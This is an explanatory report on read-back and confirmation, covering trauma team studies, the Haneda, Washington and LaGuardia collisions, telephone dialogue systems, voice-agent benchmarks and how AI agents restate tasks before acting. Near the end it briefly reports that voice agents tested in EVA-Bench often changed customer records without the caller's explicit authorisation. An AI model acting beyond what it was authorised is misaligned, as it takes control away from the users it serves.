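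*Trauma teams and time to early management* (Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2016) reports how long each team in the same Swedish simulations took to decide that the patient needed surgery. Eight of the 16 teams decided within the 15 minutes. Loops started by the leader were associated with a higher chance of reaching the decision (hazard ratio 3.88), and loops started by other members with a much lower chance (0.23). The fastest team decided in 239 seconds and closed only one loop, while two teams that closed about a third of their loops never reached a decision.

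Repetition itself probably did not make teams faster, because the result depended so much on who spoke first. Härgestam and colleagues suggest that too many messages from team members overload the team. Members may also speak up more when the leader isn't taking charge, in which case their loops result from the delay rather than cause it. The estimates are uncertain because they are based on only eight decisions, and the estimate for leaders is compatible with almost no effect.

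*Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (2025) summarises a study by Briggs which also suggests that leadership matters beyond the wording of orders. The team's overall teamwork score correlated more strongly with the leader's situational awareness and decision-making (both about 0.78) than with the leader's communication and teamwork (0.60). Good leaders may simply do many things well, including closing loops.

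Prabhakar and colleagues cite a study of a team training programme, based on crew resource management, in which surgical deaths fell by 0.5 per 1,000 operations for every quarter that a hospital took part. This is the most encouraging result on patient harm, but the programme aimed to improve teamwork in general, so here too the result doesn't isolate the effect of read-back.

Repetition probably explains much of what Boyd's anaesthetists knew, because the study compared individual facts and an ordinary reply helped less than repetition. Clear assignment and good leadership probably explain more of the teams' speed than repetition does. A trial could separate the effects of repetition and clear assignment by randomly telling leaders to name a receiver, insist on a check-back, do both or do neither.

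## Three collisions that confirmation did not prevent, 2024 to 2026

In three recent collisions, crews answered the controller, but their answers did not reveal the danger. At Haneda airport in Tokyo, a crew repeated an instruction correctly but misunderstood it. Near Washington, a helicopter crew didn't hear most of an instruction, and their reply didn't show this. At LaGuardia airport in New York, a fire crew correctly repeated a clearance that sent them in front of a landing jet.

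### Haneda: a correct read-back of a misunderstood instruction

On 2 January 2024 a Japan Coast Guard turboprop was leaving Haneda with earthquake relief supplies when a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed and ran into it from behind. Five of the six coast guard crew died. All 379 people on the Airbus escaped before fire destroyed it. The times and words below come from the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024).

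| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | The tower controller clears the Airbus to land on runway 34R |
| 17:45:10 | The coast guard crew call the tower for the first time |
| 17:45:14 | The controller says "Number one, taxi to holding point C5" |
| 17:45:18 | The first officer replies "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you" |
| 17:45:21 | The captain repeats "Number one" and then "C5" in the cockpit |
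| 17:45:25 | The captain asks for the "before takeoff" checklist |
| 17:46:13 | The aircraft passes the holding point |
| 17:46:46 | The aircraft lines up on the runway centreline |
| 17:47:27 | The Airbus hits it |

The read-back contained every part of the instruction. The controller heard no error in it and then saw the aircraft turn correctly towards C5.

The controller used "number one" to mean first in the queue to take off, but the captain understood the message as permission to enter the runway. He thought the controllers were giving his relief flight priority, because he had told airport officials its purpose when he filed the flight plan. The controller had decided that the flight needed no priority, and was sending it ahead of four other aircraft because it fitted into a gap between two landings. The crew also had no reason to expect the Airbus, because the controller had cleared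 it to land 14 seconds before their first call.

Japanese controllers number take-offs and landings separately, so a crew can be number one to take off and still have to wait for a landing aircraft. Their manual had no standard phrase for giving a crew its place in the take-off order. According to the transport ministry's (MLIT) progress list, *羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会 中間取りまとめで提言された対策の進捗状況一覧*, controllers stopped giving take-off numbers after the accident and resumed on 8 August 2024, once the ministry had briefed controllers and pilots on the risks.

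The captain later remembered the controller saying "line up and wait" and then "cleared for takeoff", but the recordings contain neither phrase. His memory of such a violent event is weak evidence of what he thought beforehand. His request for a checklist is better evidence, because coast guard crews run that checklist after receiving permission to enter a runway, and he asked for it seven seconds after the read-back began.

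The same crew had correctly followed a more explicit instruction about six minutes earlier, when another controller told them to "hold short of Runway 34L". They read that back, agreed with each other that they would hold short, and crossed only after the controller cleared them. "Taxi to holding point C5" does not mention the runway beyond C5. The controller chose the right phrase, since the Japanese manual prescribes it for an aircraft that must wait before joining a runway partway along. But a crew who planned to stop at C5 would read it back in the same words as a crew who planned to continue past it, as with the route clearance at Tenerife. If the first officer had added their next step, such as "then lining up on 34R", the controller could have corrected it.

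The investigation is not finished. Jiji Press' *Safety Board Conducts Simulation Experiment of Haneda Collision* (2025) covers a second interim report, published in December 2025. Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, describes the work as ongoing. The board may still change its account of the causes, though probably not the recorded words and times.

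### Washington: a reply that left out the manoeuvre

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter with the call sign PAT25 collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Bramble (2026) compared what the controller said with what the helicopter crew could hear. The messages are listed in the order the controller sent them. "CRJ" is the jet's model.

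| The controller's message | What the helicopter crew could hear |
|---|---|
| A CRJ is just south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, circling to land on runway 33 | The message without "circling" |
| "PAT two five you have the CRJ in sight?" | Apparently the whole question |
| "PAT two five pass behind the CRJ" | "PAT … CRJ" |

The helicopter's instructor pilot then replied, "PAT two five has uh- aircraft in sight request visual separation", and the controller approved the request. Under visual separation, a pilot watches the other aircraft and keeps clear of it. The FAA sets no minimum distance between the two aircraft.

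The third transmission was partly blocked, so the entire instruction was lost and only the names of the two aircraft got through. The crew may have thought the controller was asking again whether they could see the CRJ, and their reply fits that question well. The reply also sounded reassuring to the controller, who didn't know the crew had missed anything, but it didn't mention passing behind the jet. If he had insisted that they repeat that instruction, he would probably have discovered that they hadn't heard it.

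Even a perfect read-back might not have prevented the collision. Several other aircraft were visible nearby, and Bramble concludes that the instructor pilot was probably looking for one approaching runway 1. Only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals landed on runway 33. A crew watching the wrong aircraft could have repeated "pass behind the CRJ" word for word and believed they were complying.

The controller could therefore tell from "aircraft in sight" that the pilot saw an aircraft, but not which one. The controller's question had not included a direction or distance either. A reply such as "in sight, two miles ahead, over the bridge" would have given him a position to compare with the jet's. Communication failed in two ways in this accident. Some words never reached the crew, and the crew probably took "the CRJ" to mean the wrong aircraft.

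The instructor pilot tried to make sense of the controller's calls, telling the other pilot to "kinda come left for me" and adding, "I think that's why he's asking". The crew did not ask the controller to repeat the message.

The NTSB found that the main causes lay outside the radio exchange. It blamed the FAA for a helicopter route that ran too close to the runway approach, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation. The Army's investigation put more weight on the radio exchange. According to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026), the general who wrote the Army's report called the two broken transmissions "the most salient contributing factor", but also blamed failures in every other layer of protection.

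Both accounts can be right, since the lost words help to explain why the crew did not find the jet, while the route explains why that failure was fatal. A helicopter on the route could pass just 75 feet below an aircraft landing on runway 33, and would have even less room if it strayed from the riverbank. The Black Hawk was flying nearly 100 feet higher than its instruments showed. The NTSB's emphasis is more useful for prevention, because blocked transmissions are routine in radio work and a route with so little room leaves no allowance for them.

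### LaGuardia: a correct read-back of a dangerous clearance

On 22 March 2026 a Jazz Aviation jet, flying for Air Canada, hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The truck was leading a group of seven vehicles to an emergency on another aircraft. The account below follows the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, so the findings may change.

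| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | The tower controller clears the jet to land on runway 4 |
| 23:35:47 | The fire crews' first call fails because someone else is transmitting |
| 23:36:44 | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 23:36:51 | Red warning lights come on where taxiway D meets the runway |
| 23:37:04 | At Truck 1's request, the controller tells it to cross; the jet is about 130 feet up |
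| 23:37:07 | Truck 1's crew read the clearance back and start moving |
| 23:37:12 | The controller speaks to another aircraft, then calls for Truck 1 to stop |
| 23:37:17 | The jet's main wheels touch the runway |
| 23:37:20 | The controller again tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 23:37:24 | The jet hits the truck |

The truck's crew had asked for "Truck 1 and company" to cross runway 4 at taxiway D. The controller cleared them to cross, and the crew read the clearance back. Nothing suggests that anyone misheard or misunderstood it. The clearance itself was the mistake, because the same controller had cleared the jet to land on that runway two minutes earlier.

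Two controllers were in the tower. One was coordinating the response to the emergency, so the other was speaking on both the runway and the ground frequencies. The second controller realised the danger within seconds. Hearing the read-back may have prompted this, but that isn't in the preliminary report.

The correction then failed for a different reason. The truck's turret operator told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" but did not know who it was for. The controller had just been talking to another aircraft. The operator understood that the call was for his truck only when he heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", and by the time he looked, the truck had entered the runway.

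The crew probably lost their chance to stop because of the missing name. When the controller began the first of these transmissions, the truck was about 400 feet from the runway and moving at roughly 12 mph. By the second call, eight seconds later, it was just over 100 feet away and moving at 29 mph. It reached the runway about two seconds after that. When there is so little time to repeat a stop order, it has to be clear the first time, including about whom it is for.

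When the call at 23:35:47 failed, the jet was 3.7 nautical miles from the taxiway, about a minute and a half away. If the controller had heard that call, the vehicles might have crossed safely or been told to wait.

### Correctly transmitted and safe

Read-back compares two people's words to check that the receiver understood an instruction as the sender intended. Whether the instruction can be carried out without causing harm also depends on facts that may not appear in either message, such as where a third aircraft is.

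At Haneda, the instruction was safe and reached the crew intact, but the captain misunderstood it. At Washington, the crew didn't receive the instruction to pass behind the jet, which would have been safe. At LaGuardia, the crew received and understood the instruction, but it was unsafe. More accurate repetition could have helped only at Washington. At Haneda, the crew needed to state what they would do next, and at LaGuardia, somebody needed to compare the clearance with the position of the jet.

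At Washington and LaGuardia, the people about to act proposed the action, and the controller approved it. People are unlikely to misunderstand a plan they proposed themselves, so having them repeat it is unlikely to reveal a misunderstanding. At LaGuardia, the request, the clearance and the read-back all described the same crossing, and none mentioned the jet.

The main check in such an exchange is the approval, which works only if the person approving considers something the request leaves out. At Washington, the controller approved visual separation because the pilot reported seeing the aircraft, but the pilot was probably wrong about that. A user who receives an approval prompt from an AI agent is in a similar position to these controllers.

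Better requests could make the approver's job easier. The red lights at LaGuardia were already on when the crew of Truck 1 asked to cross. If they had said "request to cross runway 4, the entrance lights are red", the controller would have had a reason to look for an approaching aircraft before answering.

### Why the other safeguards failed

An independent barrier detects danger without relying on the words of the instruction, usually from the positions of the aircraft. Each airport had at least one, but most of these barriers depended on a busy person noticing a signal and acting on it.

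The surface monitoring system at Haneda detected the conflict seven seconds after the coast guard aircraft passed the holding point and 67 seconds before the collision. That left plenty of time to send the Airbus around for another approach. The runway turned yellow on the controllers' displays, but no alarm sounded. Three controllers told investigators they did not remember seeing the warning, or did not know whether it had appeared. The tower controller had glanced down at the same display seconds earlier to answer a colleague's question about the spacing of arrivals.

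They had also stopped relying on the system, because it often warned of conflicts that didn't exist. The tower had no rules or formal training on how to respond to its warnings. Helmke and colleagues feared the same reaction to software that raises too many false alarms about read-backs. MLIT reports that Japan added a warning sound on 31 October 2024. The sound should make the alert harder to miss, but controllers won't trust the alert unless false alarms also become rarer.

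LaGuardia's surface radar could sound an alarm, but it did not detect the conflict because it could not follow Truck 1 well enough to predict a collision. None of the seven emergency vehicles carried a transponder, and they were so close together that the system displayed them as two targets. Since 31 March 2026, Japan has addressed this weakness by requiring vehicles that approach runways at its major airports to carry position transmitters.

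Lights on the ground can warn a driver or pilot without a message from the controller. Haneda had red stop bars at the entrances to the runway, but they were out of service while the airport renewed the control system. Working stop bars might not have helped, because controllers normally used them only when visibility was 600 metres or less, and that evening it was at least 10 kilometres.

The runway entrance lights at LaGuardia worked. They turned red 13 seconds before the controller told the truck to cross, and stayed red until the truck had almost reached the runway. They went out about three seconds before the collision because the system switches them off just before a landing aircraft reaches each intersection. By then the truck was moving too fast for this to make much difference. The preliminary report does not explain why the crew drove past the red lights. The crew may not have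 noticed them, or may have trusted the clearance more. Japan plans to install more of these lights, and their value will depend partly on whether drivers and pilots stop for them after a controller has told them to go.

At Haneda, a radar controller in another room saw on a screen that the coast guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway. About 15 seconds before the collision, this controller asked the tower what was happening with the Airbus, expecting to hear that it would abandon its landing. The tower controller looked at the Airbus, saw nothing wrong with its approach, and kept watching it. Mentioning the coast guard aircraft would have directed the tower controller's attention to it.

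The pilots of the Airbus had a direct view of the runway but did not see the turboprop until just before they hit it. It was dark, and the few lights visible from behind the turboprop were white, like the runway lights around it. The aviation magazine Airways reports that early findings from the second interim report support the idea that the turboprop blended into its background.

The LaGuardia jet's cockpit recorder picked up the truck's request and the controller's clearance, so its pilots could have heard both about 20 seconds before the collision. They were about to touch down and may not have been listening for a vehicle. The regional jet's crew at Washington could not hear the helicopter's transmissions, which were on a different frequency, and the controller did not warn them about the helicopter.

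The jet at Washington had a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory warns pilots that another aircraft is near, and FAA guidance forbids them to manoeuvre on that alone. A resolution advisory shows them how to avoid it, and they must follow it even if it contradicts the controller. TCAS does not give resolution advisories close to the ground, so the crew received only a traffic advisory while turning to line up with the runway. Bramble thinks they would probably have taken avoiding action earlier if they had received a resolution advisory.

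The helicopter pilots carried tablets that could display nearby aircraft and sound an alert. They strapped the tablets to their thighs and usually didn't look at them when flying low along the route. The tablets' sound did not go through the helicopter's intercom, so the crew probably could not have heard an alert over the noise. Investigators could not establish whether the tablets were switched on.

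## Telephone systems and voice agents that read details back

When a caller says "Boston" to a telephone booking service, the caller is the sender and the software is the receiver. The first such services badly needed read-back because speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, made far more mistakes than pilots or nurses. Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* reports two trials of an Italian railway timetable service in 1993. The software correctly understood 51% of callers' sentences in the first trial and 59% in the second.

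### Explicit and implicit confirmation

A system that uses explicit confirmation asks only about the detail, as in "Did you say Boston?" With implicit confirmation, it includes the detail in its next question, as in "What day do you want to fly to Boston?" A caller who wants Boston can name a day, but one who wants Austin has to notice the error and object instead of answering. Implicit confirmation therefore relies on a relevant next move, which is one of the weaker kinds of evidence on Clark and Schaefer's list.

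Danieli and Gerbino tried both methods. In their example of explicit confirmation, a caller asks to go from Torino to Milano, and the software records Torino as Trento. It asks, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" The caller says no, but this doesn't show which city is wrong, so the software needs four more questions to replace Trento and confirm both cities.

In the implicit example, the software mistakes Milano for Merano and asks, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The caller replies that they want to leave from Milano in the evening, which corrects the city and answers the question. Doing both at once saves time, but the software now has to recognise a denial, a city and a time in one sentence, just after failing on a simpler one.

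The callers in the first trial had never used a computerised telephone service, while those in the second worked at the laboratory that built the system. The last column shows the time spent per successful call, calculated by dividing the average call length by the success rate.

| Callers | Confirmation | Calls that succeeded | Average length | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Explicit | 78% | 315 seconds | 406 seconds |
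| Newcomers | Implicit | 51% | 200 seconds | 392 seconds |
| Laboratory staff | Explicit | 97% | 309 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Laboratory staff | Implicit | 83% | 179 seconds | 215 seconds |

Explicit confirmation made calls longer but more successful. For newcomers, the gain in success almost offset the extra time. Judged only on call time, the staff did better with implicit confirmation, perhaps because they knew how to speak to the software and had fewer errors to correct.

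The trials did not isolate the effect of confirmation. The explicit version also answered questions about ticket prices and other services, which lengthened its calls. It used more single-word answers and spelling, which are easier to recognise. The implicit version told callers to contact a human operator after three failed requests to repeat something, which probably lowered its success rate.

### When is it worth asking?

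A speech recogniser can give each result a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the result is to be correct. Designers set thresholds on this score to determine how the system responds. A typical system asks the caller to repeat what they said if the score is very low, confirms a doubtful result explicitly, and confirms a likely one implicitly or not at all.

Raising the threshold for accepting an answer makes the system reject more answers it heard correctly but act on fewer it misheard, so the best threshold depends on how harmful each mistake is. Bohus and Rudnicky, in *A Principled Approach for Rejection Threshold Optimization in Spoken Dialog Systems*, estimated this harm from calls to a conference-room booking system and used the estimates to set different thresholds for different points in the conversation. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, also estimated thresholds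 from recorded dialogues, taking into account the time a question takes and the consequences of failing at the task.

In its simplest form, the rule is to confirm when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

where p is the chance that the system heard correctly. The railway trials give rough figures for an example. The staff's calls with explicit confirmation averaged 309 seconds and 21 turns, or about 15 seconds a turn, so a question and its answer cost about 30 seconds. Suppose that a wrong city forces the caller to start again, which costs another 309 seconds.

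If p is 0.59, the expected time lost by not asking is 0.41 × 309, or about 127 seconds, so the system should ask. If p is 0.95, the expected loss is only about 15 seconds, and asking would take more time than it saved. The break-even point is a p of about 0.90, but it would rise above 0.99 if the error led to a wrong ticket that took an hour to refund. The same reasoning supports the hospital practice of spelling out drug names that sound alike.

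The rule works only if the confidence score is a good guide to p. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tested thresholds on 480 recordings and chose 0.93. Of the results that contained an error, 85% scored below that threshold, but so did 25% of the correct ones. If one result in ten were wrong, the system would flag 85 wrong results and 225 correct ones in every 1,000, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

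Asking a question after every one of so many false warnings would be irritating. The system instead read doubtful results back at 140 words a minute rather than 200, or played a one-second beep first. At the slower speed, a five-second read-back takes seven seconds. Many more false warnings are tolerable when each adds two seconds instead of thirty.

### Annoyed callers and failed corrections

Confirmation can also annoy callers, which a calculation in seconds leaves out. *Robustness in Speech Based Interfaces*, a workshop paper by a designer in the telephone industry, parodies a system that asks whether the caller really said goodbye and, when the caller says "Yes", asks whether the caller really said yes. The paper still recommends confirmation where a recognition error could have severe consequences. *Requesting confirmation*, a design guide from the speech technology company Nuance, warns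 that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a call and suggests collecting a group of related details and confirming them together.

MERCURY, a flight reservation system at MIT, used implicit confirmation by default to avoid annoying callers. In *Error Detection and Recovery in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Filisko and Seneff describe a caller who hesitated after "I would like to", which the system misrecognised as a request to go to Atlanta. It replied, "Okay from Hartford to Atlanta. What date will you be traveling?" The caller gave a date and then a time of day, and listened to several flights to the wrong city. She corrected the destination only when the system invited her to change something. Her answers fit the questions, but they did not mean that she accepted Atlanta. Filisko and Seneff suggest that she probably thought she had to answer each question as it came.

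MERCURY also monitored callers' behavior for signs of trouble. It asked callers to spell a city on the telephone keypad if they seemed to repeat or replace it in two consecutive turns, or if they asked to change it. This could work well when callers complied, but many didn't. Across 172 keypad requests, callers tried to enter a city 88 times, let the system time out 50 times and hung up 34 times. The requests produced a valid city or airport 61 times (35%).

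Filisko and Seneff could not interview the callers, so the reasons are uncertain. Spelling on a keypad is awkward, and some callers may have entered the city but missed the instruction to finish with the pound key. The system used the keypad only as a last resort, so many callers were probably already frustrated. A method that works at the start of a call may fail with the same caller after several errors.

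The system could also respond to the wrong problem. One caller asked to fly to Austin, but the software misrecognised this as Boston, the caller's usual departure city, and said there were no flights from Boston to Boston. When the caller said "austin texas", the software recognised the words but made Austin the departure city. The caller then gave both cities in a full sentence. The software interpreted it correctly but still told the caller to enter the departure city on the keypad.

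Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, looked for more direct signs of misunderstanding in how people respond to explicit and implicit confirmation. They argued that a system that detected these signs could change its approach before the misunderstanding grew.

### Can current voice agents take down a detail correctly?

A voice agent is an AI agent that takes spoken instructions. Current voice agents handle much freer conversation than the railway service, but they still have trouble with names, addresses and codes. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, September 2026) presents a test that focuses on this problem.

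In each of the 200 main tasks, the agent calls someone about a record with a missing detail. It asks for the detail, notes what it heard and submits the record once. A program checks whether the submitted value is exactly right, so one wrong letter in an email address counts as a failure. The tasks cover ten kinds of detail, with ten easy and ten hard values for each.

An AI model plays the caller. It is more helpful than many real callers would be, because it spells accurately when asked and reliably corrects faulty read-backs. But it never volunteers information, so the agent has to ask for whatever it needs.

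The agent can submit only once, so it has to find any error before it submits. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call this point the "commitment boundary", where an interpretation the agent could still revise becomes a stored record, a plan or an action.

Each task takes place in three sound environments: an ordinary one, one with background noise and gaps in the audio, and one with interruptions and other conversational disturbances. Ray and Barres count a task as a robust success only if the agent gets it right in all three.

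The study tested four voice systems: OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal reasoning effort, the same model with very high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and xAI's Grok Voice. Each system did every task under two sets of instructions. The first told the agent that the record must be exactly right and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but left the method to the agent. The second required the agent to ask for the details, spell them out or read them back, get confirmation, correct any errors, and only then submit.

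A text agent passed all 200 tasks, which suggests the difficulty lay in hearing and correcting the details, not in understanding the job. Voice agents that chose their own method succeeded robustly on only 14 to 41% of tasks. The prescribed routine raised this to between 37 and 54%, a gain of 14 to 31 percentage points depending on the system. It also added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

Those seconds are usually worthwhile. In the ordinary environment, the routine prevented between 15 and 37 failures per 100 calls. It takes about 25 seconds per call, so it saves time overall if fixing a wrong record takes more than roughly one to three minutes, as correcting a wrong delivery address easily would.

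Following the routine helped GPT-Realtime-2 more than additional reasoning did. Very high reasoning effort raised robust success from 15% to 20% when the agent chose its own method, but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% when the agent followed the routine.

Some failures came from inconsistency rather than noise. Ray and Barres ran GPT-Realtime-2 with very high effort and the routine three times in the ordinary environment. It passed about 75% of the 200 tasks in each run, but only 103 in all three. Replacing two of those runs with runs in the harder environments reduced that number to 77. A company that tested such an agent only once would therefore overestimate how reliably it could handle the same request repeatedly.

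The kind of detail mattered greatly. The table shows robust success when the agents chose their own method.

| Kind of detail | Robust success |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| Personal names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Properties | 18% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Coined names | 3% |
| Medications | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow strict formats, which limit what the caller could have said. The medication names came from a standard list, but the agents did not have access to it. A pharmacy could give its agent the list, which would probably prevent many spellings that match no real drug, but not confusion between two real drugs.

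Errors also accumulate when a call involves several details. With three details to collect, agents got 75% of the individual values right but completed only 53% of the calls without an error. In another comparison, software checked each value before the agent moved on and let the agent retry after an error, which raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. Ray and Barres could not separate the effect of the check from that of the retry. Real services can make such a check only if they already hold the correct value, as when a caller gives an account number to prove their identity.

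### Why checking often fails to fix the error

In air traffic control, a wrong read-back often goes uncorrected because the controller doesn't notice it. Ray and Barres largely removed that problem by simulating a caller who corrects wrong read-backs, but most errors still went uncorrected. The table shows the results when the agents chose their own method. Checking includes reading the value back and asking the caller to spell it.

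| | GPT-Realtime-2, very high effort | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values wrong when first noted | 69% | 65% | 42% |
| Wrong values that the agent checked | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| Checked errors that ended correct | 27% | 37% | 24% |

Grok checked nearly everything, but its checked errors ended up correct least often of the three. Its overall lead seems to come mainly from recognizing more values correctly before any check.

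The residual error formula, e × (1 − s × n × c), shows how much the failed corrections matter. For GPT-Realtime-2, e is 0.69, and s, here the chance that the agent checks a wrong value, is 0.66. The chance that the caller notices, n, is close to 1, and c, the chance that the correction succeeds, is 0.27. The formula gives a residual error of about 57%, close to the 55.5% of ordinary calls that the agent failed. Checking every value without getting better at corrections would lower the error only to about 50%. Raising c to 0.9 would lower it to 28%, even if the agent checked no more often.

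The prescribed routine raised the same agent's success in ordinary calls from 44.5% to about 75%. More frequent checking, with the same correction rate as before, could not explain a gain this large, so the routine must also have helped the agent hear the value correctly at first or carry out the correction properly.

Ray and Barres also compared 347 values that agents had first recorded incorrectly. The share that ended up correct was 10% without any repair step, 26% with read-back only, 24% with spelling only, and 35% with both. These figures do not show how much each step helped, because the agents decided when to use each one. For example, they checked hard and unfamiliar details more often, which could make read-back look less effective than it is. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is stronger evidence, because each agent did the same tasks with and without the routine.

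Corrections failed partly because agents repeated the original error or invented a new value instead of using what the caller had just said. In an example from another system in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), the user corrected a name by spelling "D-U-N-Z-O", and the system replaced it with "Zoe". In a more successful example, the system asked about the doubtful parts of a statement on bank loans, and the share of wrong words fell from 41% to 2.4% over several rounds.

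A caller who spells a name to correct an error may introduce another, because the system has to recognise the spoken letters too. Filisko and Seneff note that recognisers easily confuse B, C, D, E, G, P, T, V and Z, and that people spell in different ways. Some say "Alpha Bravo Charlie", and others say "B as in Boy".

The agents also made no more checks for the simulated voices they handled worst, even though each system's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with its worst voice than with its best. Letting the agent decide when to check could therefore leave the callers it understands least with no extra protection, whereas a fixed routine at least gives every caller the same checks.

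Correction rates may be even lower in real calls, because real callers will sometimes miss errors in a read-back that the simulated caller reliably corrected.

### When the agent misspeaks the read-back

Reading an order back from a written note works only if the nurse reads the note accurately. A voice agent can fail at the same step if it stores a code correctly but says it incorrectly.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated customer service scenarios. An AI model judged from the audio whether each agent had said the right words. The systems scored between 0.91 and 0.996 out of 1, and most errors involved codes and other exact details. One system read the booking code ZKLX8E as "ZKLXIE". Another dropped the last digit of a ten-digit number, and a third inserted the name "Pavel" into the middle of a visa petition number.

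The effect of a misspoken read-back depends on who knows the correct value. If the caller supplied the code, they may try to correct a record that was already right, and the agent could then make it wrong. Less often, the agent could store a wrong letter but happen to say the right one, and the caller would confirm the error. If the code came from the agent, such as a new booking reference, the caller has nothing to compare it with. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that context won't reveal the mistake. Sending the code as a text message would avoid this problem.

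Ray and Barres' results leave out these errors because the simulated caller did not use a speech recogniser to listen to the agent. Ray and Barres separately found clear speech defects in 2.1 to 4.1% of the agents' utterances. The prescribed routine gives the agent more chances to misspeak, so it would probably work somewhat less well in real calls.

Confirmation can also make some systems stop responding. Seven of the systems that Bogavelli and colleagues tested were cascades, which use separate programs to recognise speech, choose a reply and speak it. In five of the seven, more than half of the calls that ended because the agent fell silent ended after a short reply from the caller. Many of those replies began with a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". Other systems handled short replies well but fell silent after callers spelled out a code. Read-back produces both kinds of reply,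 so designers need to test that the agent continues after each.

Other agents acted without waiting for permission. Bogavelli and colleagues found that the agent broke its instructions at least once in 61% of conversations, and a common breach was changing a record without the caller's explicit authorisation. Correcting a read-back cannot prevent an error if the agent has already made the change.

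## How AI agents restate a task before acting

An AI agent receives a typed instruction exactly as the user wrote it. Users still mistype, but lost or altered words, the errors that read-back catches best, are therefore rare. The main risk is that the agent misunderstands what the user meant. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, note that people can edit a typed message before sending it, which may prevent some misunderstandings. But typed messages also come in complete turns, so an error can go unnoticed for longer.

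Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a user types, "Move my Friday meeting with Sam to next week and tell everyone." The user wants the project review at 10:00 on Friday 11 December moved to the same time a week later, and wants the other three invitees told. The agent finds the right meeting but takes "next week" to mean the first free slot, Monday 14 December at 09:00, and "everyone" to mean the department's 60-member mailing list.

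### Four forms of confirmation

| Form | What the user sees | When it comes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The task as the agent understands it | Before the work starts | A misunderstanding, or sometimes the user's own slip |
| Clarifying question | A gap or ambiguity that the agent has noticed | Before or during the work | A misunderstanding of that one point |
| Plan approval | The steps the agent intends to take | After the agent has looked into the task, before it changes anything | A misunderstanding, and some mistaken instructions |
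| Approval prompt | One action the agent is about to take | Just before the action | A misunderstanding, or a wrong action that follows a correct plan |

A restatement covers the whole request, so it can reveal a misunderstanding that the agent doesn't suspect. Clarifying questions miss these misunderstandings because the agent asks only about what it knows is unclear. The agent in the example might ask which day would suit, but it would not ask who "everyone" is, because it has already assumed an answer. The advantage of a question is that the user has to reply, whereas a user can skip over a restatement.

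An agent that submits a plan has usually looked into the task first. It may have opened Sam's calendar and found that Sam is on leave all next week, which would expose a mistake in the instruction. A plan also shows the order of the steps, so the user can see, for example, that an email would go out before Sam has agreed to the new time. But a long plan gives the user more to check.

An approval prompt comes later than other restatements and covers less of the task. It shows the user the actual values the agent has chosen, but the user may, for example, approve a new meeting time before learning that the agent also plans to send an email. Asking about every action would wear users out, so designers usually reserve prompts for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo.

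### The meeting request, read back

The agent could respond to the meeting request in at least four ways. The table shows which of the agent's two mistakes the user could see in each response.

| Reply | Wrong date | Wrong recipients |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | Hidden | Hidden |
| "I'll move your Friday meeting with Sam to next week and tell everyone" | Hidden | Hidden |
| "I'll move Friday's project review with Sam to early next week and let everyone involved know" | Partly visible | Hidden |
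| "Project review with Sam Ortiz: Fri 11 Dec 10:00 → Mon 14 Dec 09:00. Email to: whole department (60 people)" | Visible | Visible |

The verbatim echo adds almost nothing, because the user's words are already on the screen. The paraphrase is misleading about the recipients. The user meant "everyone involved," but the agent is about to email 60 people.

This can happen because the language model writes the paraphrase separately from its commands to the calendar and email programs, and nothing ensures that the two match. In the last row, ordinary software has copied the date, person and recipients from the pending actions, the commands the agent has prepared but not yet sent. The user is therefore checking what will actually happen, much as a doctor checks the written order when a nurse reads it back from the note instead of from memory.

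The comparison holds only if the software carries out those exact commands. If the agent can change the email after the user has approved it, the display offers no more protection than a correct read-back does when the pilot then sets the dial wrong. The software also has to show the commands in a form the user can read, since a calendar program may identify a meeting by a string of digits and store its time in another time zone.

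Missing actions are harder to catch. If the agent had forgotten to prepare an email, the user would see only a correct calendar change and would have to remember that there should also be an email.

### How often agents ask

Early chatbots rarely checked their understanding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message in recorded conversations from teaching, emotional support and persuasion. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support and persuasion conversations, it never asked for clarification. Further experiments suggested that training models on people's preferences between answers, a standard step in building a chatbot, made these questions and acknowledgements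 rarer.

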